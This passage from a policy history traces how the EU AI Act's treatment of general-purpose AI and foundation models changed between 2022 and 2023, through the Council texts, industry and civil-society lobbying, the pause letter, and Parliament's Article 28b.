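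Under the French Article 4b, a general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, had to meet many of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, most of the rules on information for users, and Article 15. The developer had these duties even when selling a pre-trained model that the customer was going to fine-tune.

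France also had to find a substitute for the intended purpose, which general-purpose systems lacked. Wherever a requirement mentioned the intended purpose, developers were to read it as the system's possible use for high-risk purposes. OpenAI would have had to manage the risks of GPT-3 as a possible hiring tool, exam grader and credit scorer before any customer had built one. France softened this demand slightly by telling developers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so they would not have needed to take measures that nobody yet knew how to carry out.

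The French text compares with FLI's articles as follows.

| Subject | FLI's draft articles | French text of May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What the system is able to do | What the provider intends the system to do |
| Systems covered | All general-purpose systems | Those that may have high-risk uses, with exceptions |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Full compliance | Compliance, in light of the state of the art |
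| Risk management, data and documentation | "To the fullest extent possible" | Compliance, in light of the state of the art |
| Logs and human oversight | "To the fullest extent possible" | No duty |
| Foreseeable misuse | A separate duty to assess it | No separate duty |
| Help for downstream companies | Instructions and safety information | Instructions, cooperation and necessary information |
| Review after sale | Regular checks for new risks | Post-market monitoring |
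| Registration in the EU database | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment before sale | By a notified body | By the developer |
| Responsible companies | Developer and adapting company | Developer and adapting company |

France was stricter than FLI on some points. It made risk management and data governance mandatory, where FLI had asked for best efforts. Unlike FLI's articles, the French text also required developers to cooperate with the companies using their systems and to give them the information they needed to comply. The recruitment firm could therefore have asked OpenAI a specific question about the training data and expected an answer, although OpenAI could still have protected its trade secrets.

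The difference between the definitions mattered only for a system that turned out to be more general than its developer had planned, where France's wording would have caused trouble. GPT-3 met both definitions, since OpenAI plainly intended it to translate, answer questions and do many other things.

The French text required a much weaker check before sale than FLI's did. Developers of general-purpose AI would assess themselves under a shortened version of a procedure called internal control. In the full procedure, a company verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. General-purpose developers could leave out the quality management system. They would have to keep the documentation for ten years in case a national authority asked for it, but nobody outside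 the company had to see it before the product went on sale.

In Article 4c, France also proposed exempting developers from these duties if their instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. OpenAI, for example, could have told customers not to use GPT-3 for recruitment or anything else on the high-risk list. A recruitment firm that did so anyway would have had to meet the whole list of duties itself, with no right to OpenAI's help, as under Article 52a.

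The developer had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A developer who later noticed a statistically significant trend of misuse had to take all necessary measures to stop it. The effect of these conditions would have depended on how strictly "sufficient reasons" was read. The maker of a popular language model nearly always has some reason to think that someone will misuse it, so a strict reading would have invalidated almost every exclusion, while a lenient one would have let developers avoid most of the new rules with one line in their terms of service.

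The last exception, Article 55a, freed micro, small and medium-sized companies from all the duties in Article 4b. The EU usually defines these as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue or assets. Sparing small businesses was popular with the member states, but staff numbers are a poor guide to a model's risks, since a small laboratory can build a powerful model. The exemption could also hurt the companies it was meant to help. If the recruitment firm had bought its model from another small company, the seller would not have had to tell it anything.

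### The member states divide

National officials discussed the French text in the Council's telecommunications working party on 17 May, as reported in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The minutes that Schyns obtained record considerable debate. Some states welcomed the inclusion of general-purpose AI, while others insisted that it should "not be covered by the regulation". Schyns does not name the states, so it is unclear how large each camp was or whether the most influential governments in the Council were in favour.

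According to Schyns, the Commission had by this time changed its mind and now supported defining general-purpose AI and including it in the Act. The French text made this easier to accept because it tied the duties to possible high-risk uses, in keeping with the logic of the original proposal. FLI's demand to cover all general-purpose systems by default would have departed further from that proposal.

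The presidency's progress report for the telecommunications ministers' meeting on 3 June did not reflect the disagreement. It is dated 16 May, one day before the working party met. In it, France presented its revision of the rules on general-purpose AI as part of the work it had done, and did not include the subject in its list of questions that needed further analysis.

FLI announced the French text to its supporters under the heading "France backs major FLI position". Jones told them that builders of general-purpose AI would have to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain a risk management system. This was correct, and Tegmark had asked for the first of these requirements, Article 15, in March. Jones did not mention that developers would assess themselves or that they could opt out by excluding high-risk uses. Whatever part FLI had played in the reversal, the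 text was only a proposal from the presidency. France's presidency ended on 30 June, and the Czech government took over a draft that some member states did not want at all.

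## Industry opposition and the Council's compromise, June to December 2022

The Czech government took over the presidency of the Council on 1 July 2022 and inherited the French articles on general-purpose AI, which put many of the high-risk requirements on the developers of such systems. Google, Microsoft and Europe's main business associations wanted the Council to drop the articles. The Council kept them, but the version ministers adopted on 6 December left the Commission to work out later what developers would have to do.

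### The case against regulating developers

The companies shared the premise of the Commission's 2021 draft that the risk lies in how people use AI. A travel agency may use a language model to plan holidays and an employer may use it to rank job applicants, but only the employer's use can unfairly deny somebody a job. If OpenAI had to prepare GPT-3 for hiring, exam grading and credit scoring, the travel agency would help to pay for safeguards it did not need.

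The companies also had a more technical objection, which is harder to answer: a developer could not meet some requirements without knowing how customers would use its model. It could gather training data suited to Finnish job applicants or Spanish schoolchildren, as Article 10 required, but not to every group a customer might have in mind. Human oversight raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which employee checks the rankings, and OpenAI does not know who works in its customers' personnel departments. A developer would therefore have to declare its model compliant on these points without being able to check that it was.

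Google made this case in public before France published its text. Marian Croak, its vice-president in charge of responsible AI, told a Politico conference in April 2022 that general-purpose models should not have to comply with the high-risk rules, and that only companies that adapted a model to a high-risk task should have to. Schyns notes that Google sponsored the event, which featured Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, and Axel Voss, a shadow rapporteur.

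Google complained privately to the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a paper of 11 July 2022, which Schyns obtained through a freedom of information request, it wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft went further that autumn in an open letter to the Czech presidency. It saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI, and wrote that without knowing a tool's purpose there was "no way of being able to comply with any of the requirements".

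"Any" is too strong, because a developer can record where it got its training data, stop attackers from tampering with that data and measure how often its model produces made-up information without knowing who the customers are. Google's claim is narrower and more plausible, but France had already left the article on human oversight out of developers' duties and told developers to take account of the state of the art when meeting the others.

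On 27 September BSA (2022), a software trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, published a joint statement by ten industry associations. The associations urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. They thought the proposals would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI", damage open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe.

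The associations' objection about low-risk AI had some merit. The French text covered every general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose, which is nearly all of them, even if most customers wanted only low-risk help, such as with emails. But a developer willing to serve only low-risk customers could avoid coverage by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions.

Their argument about open source was weaker. Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) quotes their claim that open-source developers would have to comply "at all phases of development, regardless of market placement", and that everyone who had worked on the code would be responsible. The French text did cover open-source systems, but it required the provider to meet the duties before putting the system on the market. A volunteer who fixed a bug in an unreleased model was not a provider. Open-source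 developers do face a difficulty after release, because they cannot see who is using a model that anyone can download, or stop them. The Mozilla Foundation, which opposed any exemption for general-purpose AI, also worried that some of the proposals would discourage people from publishing open models.

BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, wrote on 30 November that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It predicted that Europe would be cut off from products that used general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. This is one of the better industry arguments, because the easiest way for a developer to deal with the French text was to stop serving hospitals, schools and employers. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities in their contracts. That might work between Microsoft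 and Siemens, but it would help a small recruitment firm less because, as Edwards had pointed out, such a firm was highly unlikely to get a contract that let it demand changes from its supplier.

In September the American government also sent the Czech presidency a "non-paper", an unofficial note that lets a government state a view without formally committing itself. Its argument was much the same as Microsoft's. Schyns quotes the American warning that applying the Act's risk-management obligations to all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". The government also urged the Europeans to distinguish the original manufacturers from the organisations that deployed AI for high-risk purposes.

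### The small firms' reply

Large companies often argued on behalf of small ones. Microsoft had raised the Act's effect on start-ups with the Commission as early as July 2021. But when large technology companies asked some members of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance to sign the BSA letter, the alliance, a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, advised them not to. Its secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti, told Schyns that the alliance saw no benefit for them.

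Another group, Allied for Startups, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, although it says they have no vote and that it forms its positions with its member associations. It defended signing by saying that many European start-ups would also fall under the rules. This is hard to reconcile with the French text, which exempted micro, small and medium-sized companies from the developers' duties, so only start-ups that had outgrown the category would have been affected. In July 2022 three members of Parliament had complained to the Parliament's president about "covert misleading ways" of lobbying through groups that claimed to represent small firms, including Allied for Startups. The complaint was about a different law, the Digital Services Act, and Schyns found no public follow-up.

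Like Edwards, the alliance pointed out in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that a small firm has no access to the original developer's data. It added that the firm cannot guarantee that the developer managed risk and quality properly, and would depend entirely on the developer's good faith.

Google and the small firms each said that some of the same requirements were impossible for them to meet. Both were largely right, because Google did not know the purpose a system would be used for and the small firms did not know the data behind it. That is a good reason to split a requirement like Article 10 between them, but the industry associations wanted to leave all of it with the firm that had less information. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for less than full compliance from developers. It wanted them to carry "a fair share of the burden" and make their systems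 conform "as much as possible" before sale, which is close to the "fullest extent possible" in FLI's draft articles.

BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi wanted obligations to go to the "entities best placed" to meet them, as Morrison (2022) reported in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'*. The Mozilla Foundation stated the principle in almost the same words but disagreed on what followed from it, applying it to both the original developers and the companies adapting their systems for high-risk uses.

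### The civil society letter of October 2022

On 25 October the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter to the members of the European Parliament with nine other organisations, under a title beginning *Call for better protections of people affected* (2022). The other signatories were:

- Access Now, Bits of Freedom, Electronic Frontier Norway, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Homo Digitalis and Panoptykon, which campaign for digital rights
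- the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which work on civil liberties more broadly
- The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance

Most of these groups had become involved in the AI Act through work on surveillance, discrimination and privacy, and the letter covered only harms of that kind. Its examples were extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, bias against Muslims and the disclosure of personal data. It did not mention extreme risks, which were the reason for FLI's interest in AI.

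The letter's wording shows FLI's influence. It defines general-purpose systems by what they can do or can be adapted to do, including tasks "for which they were not intentionally and specifically trained". The definition comes from a paper dated three weeks earlier, which Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk of FLI wrote with three others. The letter also argues that one system can be the foundation for several hundred applications, all with the same flaws, as FLI had argued in its papers that spring.

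The signatories wanted developers to have "ex-ante" obligations, which must be met before a product goes on sale. Developers would manage risk and quality, govern their data, write the technical documentation, and test for accuracy and robustness. The companies using their systems would handle human oversight and any documentation, logging and extra testing that a particular high-risk use required, especially if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that use. The signatories argued that leaving everything to these companies would make the systems less safe, because such companies generally do not control the model, could not make sense of the vast amount of data even if they did, and do not know the design choices behind it.

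The letter answered the industry more directly than FLI had before, by accepting that some duties belong with whoever chooses the use. But it also asked developers to fulfil "all requirements" in the chapter on high-risk systems, which include human oversight. FLI's own draft articles had avoided this contradiction by asking for most of the requirements only as far as possible. Unlike the draft articles, the letter did not call for a notified body to inspect general-purpose systems before sale.

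The signatories also claimed that only "a handful" of developers existed, all very well-resourced. But their examples included BLOOM, a language model that an open research collaboration had built with public computing power. They proposed no lighter treatment for such projects, leaving the industry's open-source objection unanswered.

### Who met members of Parliament

EDRi gave the alliance regular access to members of Parliament, which FLI lacked. Schyns counted 1,012 meetings about AI that members had declared by mid-January 2023, with 551 different lobbyists. Companies had 39 per cent of the meetings and trade associations 17 per cent. Academics, think tanks and civil society groups together had about a quarter.

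| Organisation | Declared meetings on AI |
|---|---|
| Google | 28 |
| BEUC, the European consumer organisation | 18 |
| Microsoft | 14 |
| Siemens | 12 |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | 11 |
| Meta | 10 |
| Bosch, Huawei, AlgorithmWatch and DOT Europe | 9 each |

FLI was not among the ten organisations with the most meetings, so it probably had fewer than nine. Google had the most, but its meetings made up less than 3 per cent of the total, and two of the top five organisations were civil society groups. The imbalance comes from the many other companies and associations that each had one or two meetings.

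Parltrack, a project that collects data on the Parliament's work, gathered the declarations for the count on 16 January 2023. The 35,287 declarations covered all subjects. Schyns counted a meeting as about AI if its title or the related field mentioned artificial intelligence, in any language, or Parliament's special committee on AI.

The method has several gaps. Reporting was voluntary for most members, and some of those who had to declare their meetings did so only after Schyns contacted them. Two shadow rapporteurs from the far-right Identity and Democracy group declared none even then. Meetings with assistants do not appear, so FLI's workshop for parliamentary assistants that spring would not have counted. The count also doesn't separate general-purpose AI from other AI topics, and Siemens and Bosch may well have come to talk about industrial machinery. It is reasonable evidence of who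 had access to Parliament on AI in general, but not of who won the argument over GPT-3.

In amendments filed in the European Parliament by June 2022, the Greens and the Left wanted to classify any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The centre-right European People's Party proposed a limited assessment covering risk management, data governance, transparency and the Article 15 requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists reused the main sentence of the Slovenian exemption.

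Renew, the liberal group, proposed that original developers should "only have to comply with the provisions on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Schyns groups this with the right-of-centre positions that resembled the industry's. It was also close to what Max Tegmark had asked for at the hearing in March, when he presented compliance with those provisions, set out in Article 15, as the main remedy. Whether or not Renew had Tegmark in mind, its proposal made his main remedy the most that developers would have to do, which was a risk of bringing such a narrow demand to Parliament.

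### The Czech presidency postpones the duties

The Czech presidency did not include general-purpose AI among the four questions it put to the member states in its first policy debate, on 5 July. The Council's compromise text of 23 September made the decisive change. France had proposed that the law apply selected high-risk requirements directly. Under the new text, the law would instead oblige the Commission to adopt an implementing act, a detailed rule made later under powers granted by the law. The presidency said it had drafted the text from the governments' written comments and wanted to "tailor the requirements" to the characteristics of general-purpose systems.

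Schyns concludes that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". The dates only partly support this. BSA published its statement four days after the Czech text, and was still criticising the French one. BusinessEurope's statement came two months later. Google's July paper was early enough to influence the text, but it went to the Commission. The American note reached Prague at some point in September. Private contacts with governments may have had more influence, and diplomats do not have to declare them.

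A simpler explanation is also that an implementing act let the member states agree on a text, even though they had disagreed in May over whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI at all. The companies had not asked for an implementing act either. The *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), which Czech industry sent in November, warned that leaving the matter to the Commission would "prolong legal uncertainty".

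In October the Council presidency added the division of labour between developers and their customers to the factors the Commission would have to consider. It also made developers of general-purpose AI liable to fines, and described this as correcting an omission. On 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final version, and ministers then adopted it unchanged.

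### The general approach, article by article

In its general approach, which is its negotiating position on the whole bill, the Council of the European Union gave general-purpose AI its own title, Title IA, with three articles. It kept the French definition.

Article 4a limited the developers' duties to those in Article 4b, apart from general provisions such as the Act's bans and disclosure rules. As in the French text, the duties applied even if the customer was going to fine-tune the model.

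Article 4b postponed the high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk purpose until a Commission implementing act applied. The Commission had to adopt the act within 18 months of the law's entry into force and could "specify and adapt" the requirements in the light of technical feasibility, the market and the value chain. An act adopted on time would not necessarily have delayed anything, since the Commission's 2021 draft already gave companies two years to prepare for most of the law. But the Council provided no fallback if the Commission was late, so developers would have no high-risk requirements to meet in the meantime.

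The implementing act would also move the decision away from Parliament. Under the procedure the Council chose, a committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft. The Council cited this as an advantage because the member states would "keep the final say".

On paper, the Council's list of requirements was longer than France's because it referred to the entire chapter on high-risk systems, including logs and human oversight. But the Council had softened that chapter. Training data now had to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible", which met one of the industry's more reasonable complaints. The Council had also deleted the step in Article 9 that required providers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. FLI had wanted more attention to such misuse in the law since its first position paper, so the deletion was a loss for FLI, though it was outside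 the title on general-purpose AI.

Article 4b kept the French text's shortened form of internal control for the check before sale, so no notified body would be involved.

The article also kept the duty to cooperate with companies that built high-risk products and to give them the information they needed. This duty did not have to wait for the implementing act on the requirements, which makes it the most useful provision for the recruitment firm. Under the article, the Commission "may" adopt further rules on what information developers had to share. In written comments held in the Council's files, one government supported a Danish proposal and wanted to make those rules compulsory, but the Council kept "may". The same government suggested that only authorities should see the sensitive information, so that other firms could build on a general-purpose system without repeating the full assessment.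 FLI's draft articles had not included such an arrangement.

Article 4c kept the French exemption for developers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, with the same conditions about good faith and likely misuse. The Czech presidency changed the text so that a developer had to act when it learned of misuse, without waiting for a statistically significant trend, but its measures only had to be proportionate to the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risks. In *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), FLI objected to loopholes in the rules on general-purpose AI.

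The position of the firm with the CV-ranking tool still depended almost entirely on whether OpenAI used this exemption. If it did not, the firm could ask OpenAI about the training data and would eventually get a model that OpenAI had checked against some version of the requirements.

### Who gained what

The companies had failed to get general-purpose AI removed, and some of them disliked the compromise almost as much as the French text. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that it was inappropriate to leave such a central question to the EU's administration. It also wanted a wider exemption, under which a developer could rely on having excluded high-risk uses unless it was actively promoting the system for them. The developer could also allow a particular customer to use the system for a high-risk purpose if that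 customer agreed in writing to take over the developer's obligations. For a developer with OpenAI's bargaining power, this would have restored the Slovenian division of duties by contract.

Google also had doubts about the exemption. The Commission told the company that a developer could avoid the obligations by stating that its system could not be used for high-risk purposes, and the minutes recorded this as a concern for Google, according to Schyns. She does not explain why, but one likely reason is that Google would have had to turn away valuable customers such as banks, hospitals and employers to use the exemption.

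Even so, the companies were in a better position at the end of the year than in June. The list of specific duties they faced in June had become, by December, one that the Commission could still adapt, with consultations in which they could argue again that parts of it were technically impossible. The presidency also promised a detailed impact assessment, which BusinessEurope had asked for, although Article 4b did not mention one. The companies kept self-assessment and the exemption, both of which France had already offered them.

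All the member states now accepted that developers of general-purpose AI should have their own duties and pay fines if they broke the rules. This was a gain for FLI, as the Slovenian presidency had proposed a year earlier to give these developers no duties. FLI did not get coverage of all general-purpose systems by default or an outside check, and the content of the high-risk requirements that the Council accepted was not settled. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022), FLI reported the outcome in one neutral sentence, stating that implementing acts would address general-purpose systems.

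The national governments probably gained most. They had ended their dispute by postponing the decision, and had kept control of it. But their title on general-purpose AI was now part of the Council's mandate, so the subject would come up in the trilogues whatever Parliament did. Parliament, to which FLI and its allies had addressed their letter, had not yet adopted a position.

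## ChatGPT, the pause letter and the Parliament's position, January to June 2023

The Council had finished its text before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the chatbot had its first real effect on the bill in Parliament. Volpicelli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that the chatbot was sending lawmakers "back to the drawing board". Two German MEPs had delivered speeches drafted by ChatGPT to show why the technology needed reining in.

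The rapporteurs did not at first plan to do much about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache said it was "not going to be covered" in depth, according to *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a reconstruction by Coulter and Mukherjee for Reuters. He said he was more afraid of "Big Brother" than of "the Terminator". By April he was negotiating an article of the Act on generative AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later wrote in Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT had made the gap in the draft law "politically impossible to ignore" but had not revealed it. This is fair, since Parliament's political groups had filed amendments on general-purpose AI by June 2022.

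### Text generators as a high-risk use

In the same month, Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, called for adding text generators to the high-risk list in Annex III. According to The European Conservative, they wanted to limit the use of such systems in disinformation campaigns. Their approach kept the Commission's original method of listing sensitive uses.

The wording covered systems that generate, from limited human input, complex text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, a LinkedIn post about the amendments, shows that the rapporteurs had two versions. Tudorache and his colleagues exempted text that a human had reviewed and that someone in the EU took legal or editorial responsibility for, while Benifei and his colleagues exempted work that was evidently artistic or fictional.

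The proposal's wording predated ChatGPT, though commentators treated the proposal as a panicked reaction to the chatbot. OpenAI had objected to the same phrase in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT.

The post argued that the amendment would not have covered ChatGPT, because its users know that a machine is writing. That depends on who the "person" in the amendment is. If it means the reader of a fake news article, ChatGPT could well have been covered, and the exemption for reviewed text makes more sense. Either way, the amendment was a poor answer to the problems FLI had raised. A chatbot that identified itself as a machine could still be biased against Muslims, and the amendment would not have covered a tool that ranks CVs, since such a tool doesn't write novels or news articles.

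Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* quotes Axel Voss, the German centre-right shadow rapporteur, as objecting that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Using a chatbot to describe flats for an estate agency would have been an obvious example, at least if nobody checked the descriptions. Voss did not oppose regulating the underlying systems, and FLI had cited him a year earlier as an ally on covering general-purpose AI by default.

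On 14 March the rapporteurs presented a separate proposal on general-purpose AI. Fortune (2023) reported that critics of the Council's version found its definition too vague and its obligations too heavy for open-source projects. Over the next month the negotiators moved towards a narrower category, foundation models, with its own obligations.

### The pause letter in Brussels

In late March FLI published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The letter was addressed to the whole world and did not propose amendments to the AI Act, but the members of Parliament working on the Act responded to it.

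Twelve of the Parliament's negotiators signed *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), published on 17 April. They included both rapporteurs, along with Voss and other negotiators from the centre-right, centre-left, liberal, Green and conservative groups. Nobody from the Left or the far-right Identity and Democracy group signed.

The members shared "some of the concerns" in FLI's letter and agreed with what they took to be its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause. They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI, and promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. Tudorache told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another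 signal" that the issue needed serious political attention.

More importantly for the Act, the members also wrote that the law was meant to cover specific high-risk uses and now needed complementary rules for powerful general-purpose systems. FLI had been criticizing the draft's reliance on intended purpose since August 2021, and negotiators from five political groups now publicly accepted that regulating uses was not enough.

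The pause letter probably added urgency to work that was already under way, as did the popularity of ChatGPT and public calls for regulation from Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner. The rapporteurs had presented their proposal on general-purpose AI two weeks before the letter appeared. Coulter and Mukherjee describe the negotiators working out the new rules in just 11 days, but a draft dated 14 April, three days before the members' reply, already contains most of the later article on foundation models. That draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), marks its changes from a still earlier version.

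The provision in the April draft closest to the letter's subject covered "large training runs", meaning those that needed computing resources above a very high threshold. It would have required a new AI Office to record and monitor these runs and to report every year on the development of foundation models, but it would not have given the office power to stop a run.

### Critics who wanted the same developers covered

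SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted that another group of experts had asked the EU for wider rules shortly before the members replied. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, published the experts' policy brief in April. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the institute led the work with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation and several others. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 institutional and individual signatories.

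The brief argued that the Act should cover the original developers of general-purpose AI throughout the product cycle because, as FLI had also argued, downstream companies could not effectively fix a model's flaws. It also opposed letting developers "relinquish responsibility using a standard legal disclaimer". The Council's text in effect allowed this by exempting developers who excluded high-risk uses. FLI's draft articles had not included such an exemption either.

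The two groups had different reasons. The brief focused on harms that AI had already caused and on companies that profited from distant applications while avoiding responsibility for them. FLI had come to the subject through its concern with extreme risks. This affected what each group wanted the law to cover. Hanna warned that limiting the definition to "a set of relatively new technologies" would weaken the Act, and the brief recommended the Council's broad definition, which critics had called fuzzy.

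They also disagreed on how to check a model. FLI had proposed that a notified body certify general-purpose systems before sale. The brief warned that endorsing narrow methods of evaluation could produce a "superficial checkbox exercise", because researchers still disagreed about how to test these models. This was a good objection, since an inspector in 2023 would have had few agreed tests to apply, and a certificate might have given customers more confidence than it deserved.

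Gebru was also one of the pause letter's sharpest critics. In the letter, FLI cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that she had written with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that the letter's useful recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harm to what people and corporations do with automated systems now, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

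The four authors described FLI as a "longtermist" organisation, one that gives great weight to the distant future (quoted in Axbom 2023). Mitchell told Reuters that the letter asserted priorities that benefit "the supporters of FLI", and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Corporate Europe Observatory went further, arguing that talk of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, helped large technology companies. It said their executives could use such talk to get meetings with senior politicians and make voluntary promises about the distant future, while attention moved away from discrimination and surveillance.

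FLI's work on the Act answers part of this criticism. In its papers, FLI had argued from present harms such as religious bias, and it had campaigned alongside digital rights groups. In July 2023 it was still arguing that developers should act because this would mitigate "widely dispersed harms" at their source. Duties of that kind would have applied to models already on sale. The companies were telling the EU to regulate applications rather than models, so FLI's legal demands directly opposed their position.

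The text Parliament was negotiating shows little sign of distraction either. Its new article covered fundamental rights, democracy, copyright and the environment, and did not mention extinction. The critics had a stronger case about scope, because attention to the most impressive models made it easier to write rules for those models and leave other general-purpose systems with few duties.

### OpenAI's lobbying

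OpenAI also preferred the narrower category. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses documents obtained for Time magazine through freedom of information requests to show that three of the company's staff met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The staff worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page White Paper, which stated that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but that it had capabilities customers could use in high-risk ways.

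The White Paper recommended scrapping the amendment on text that falsely appeared human. OpenAI thought it would be enough to label AI-generated content and tell users they were dealing with a machine. It also described its own safety measures at length, called them "industry-leading", and suggested that these measures should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate".

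Some of OpenAI's other requests were reasonable. It wanted to be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment. It also argued that drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a teacher to choose from, should not count as high-risk just because it happened in employment or education. Ranking applicants affects their chances of getting a job much more directly than writing the advert does.

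OpenAI kept up its contacts in 2023 and demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission on 31 March. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green shadow rapporteur, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had also given her a presentation, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and called for "flexibility". In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat.

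Parliament's final position did not include the amendment on text generators. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi) after reading OpenAI's White Paper. An OpenAI spokesperson told Billy Perrigo of TIME that the company had supported the late introduction of foundation models as a separate category.

This shows that the result suited OpenAI, but is weaker evidence that OpenAI caused it. The White Paper went to the Commission and the Council, and Google and Microsoft had been making similar arguments for longer. Members such as Voss also had their own objections. Svenja Hahn, a liberal shadow rapporteur, told Reuters that there had been calls to ban ChatGPT or class it as high-risk, and praised the compromise as "innovation-friendly" because it did neither. The compromise would still regulate OpenAI by giving it duties for GPT-4 itself, whether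 or not anybody used the model for a high-risk purpose such as hiring.

### Article 28b

Parliament's committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, Euronews (2023) reported. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament.

It defined a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, as quoted by Inside Privacy. GPT-4 was clearly one. Article 28b, published with the rest of Parliament's amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set out what its developer had to do before putting it on the market:

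- Identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, using appropriate methods "such as" the involvement of independent experts. The developer also had to document the risks it could not remove.
- Use only datasets that had gone through appropriate data governance, including checks on the suitability of the sources and on possible bias.
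- Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. Interpretability means that people can understand how the model reaches its results, and corrigibility means that they can correct it.
- Reduce energy use and waste, once the relevant technical standards existed, and build the model so that its consumption could be measured.
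- Write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions for the companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years.
- Set up a quality management system and register the model in the EU database.

Developers of generative AI also had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Voss had wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission before using their work, but the other negotiators rejected this as too restrictive.

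The duties applied to open-source models and to models sold as a service. Unlike the Council's text, Article 28b had no exemption for developers who excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, and its requirements did not depend on a later implementing act. FLI and the AI Now Institute had both wanted duties that developers could not disclaim, and Parliament adopted such duties for foundation models.

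Parliament did not adopt FLI's proposal for a notified body, and the requirement to involve independent experts was weakened during the negotiations. The April draft required their involvement in both managing risks and evaluating the model, whereas the June text gave it as an example of an appropriate method. A developer could therefore argue that doing all the testing internally was also appropriate.

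The negotiators also removed a requirement for "know your business customer" checks, which FLI would ask for in July. The April draft would have required OpenAI to collect its business customers' identity details and a promise to obey EU law, and then to check samples of those customers to see how they were actually using the model. This would have helped a developer discover misuse, but it would have reduced customers' privacy and been unlikely to work for a model that anyone could download.

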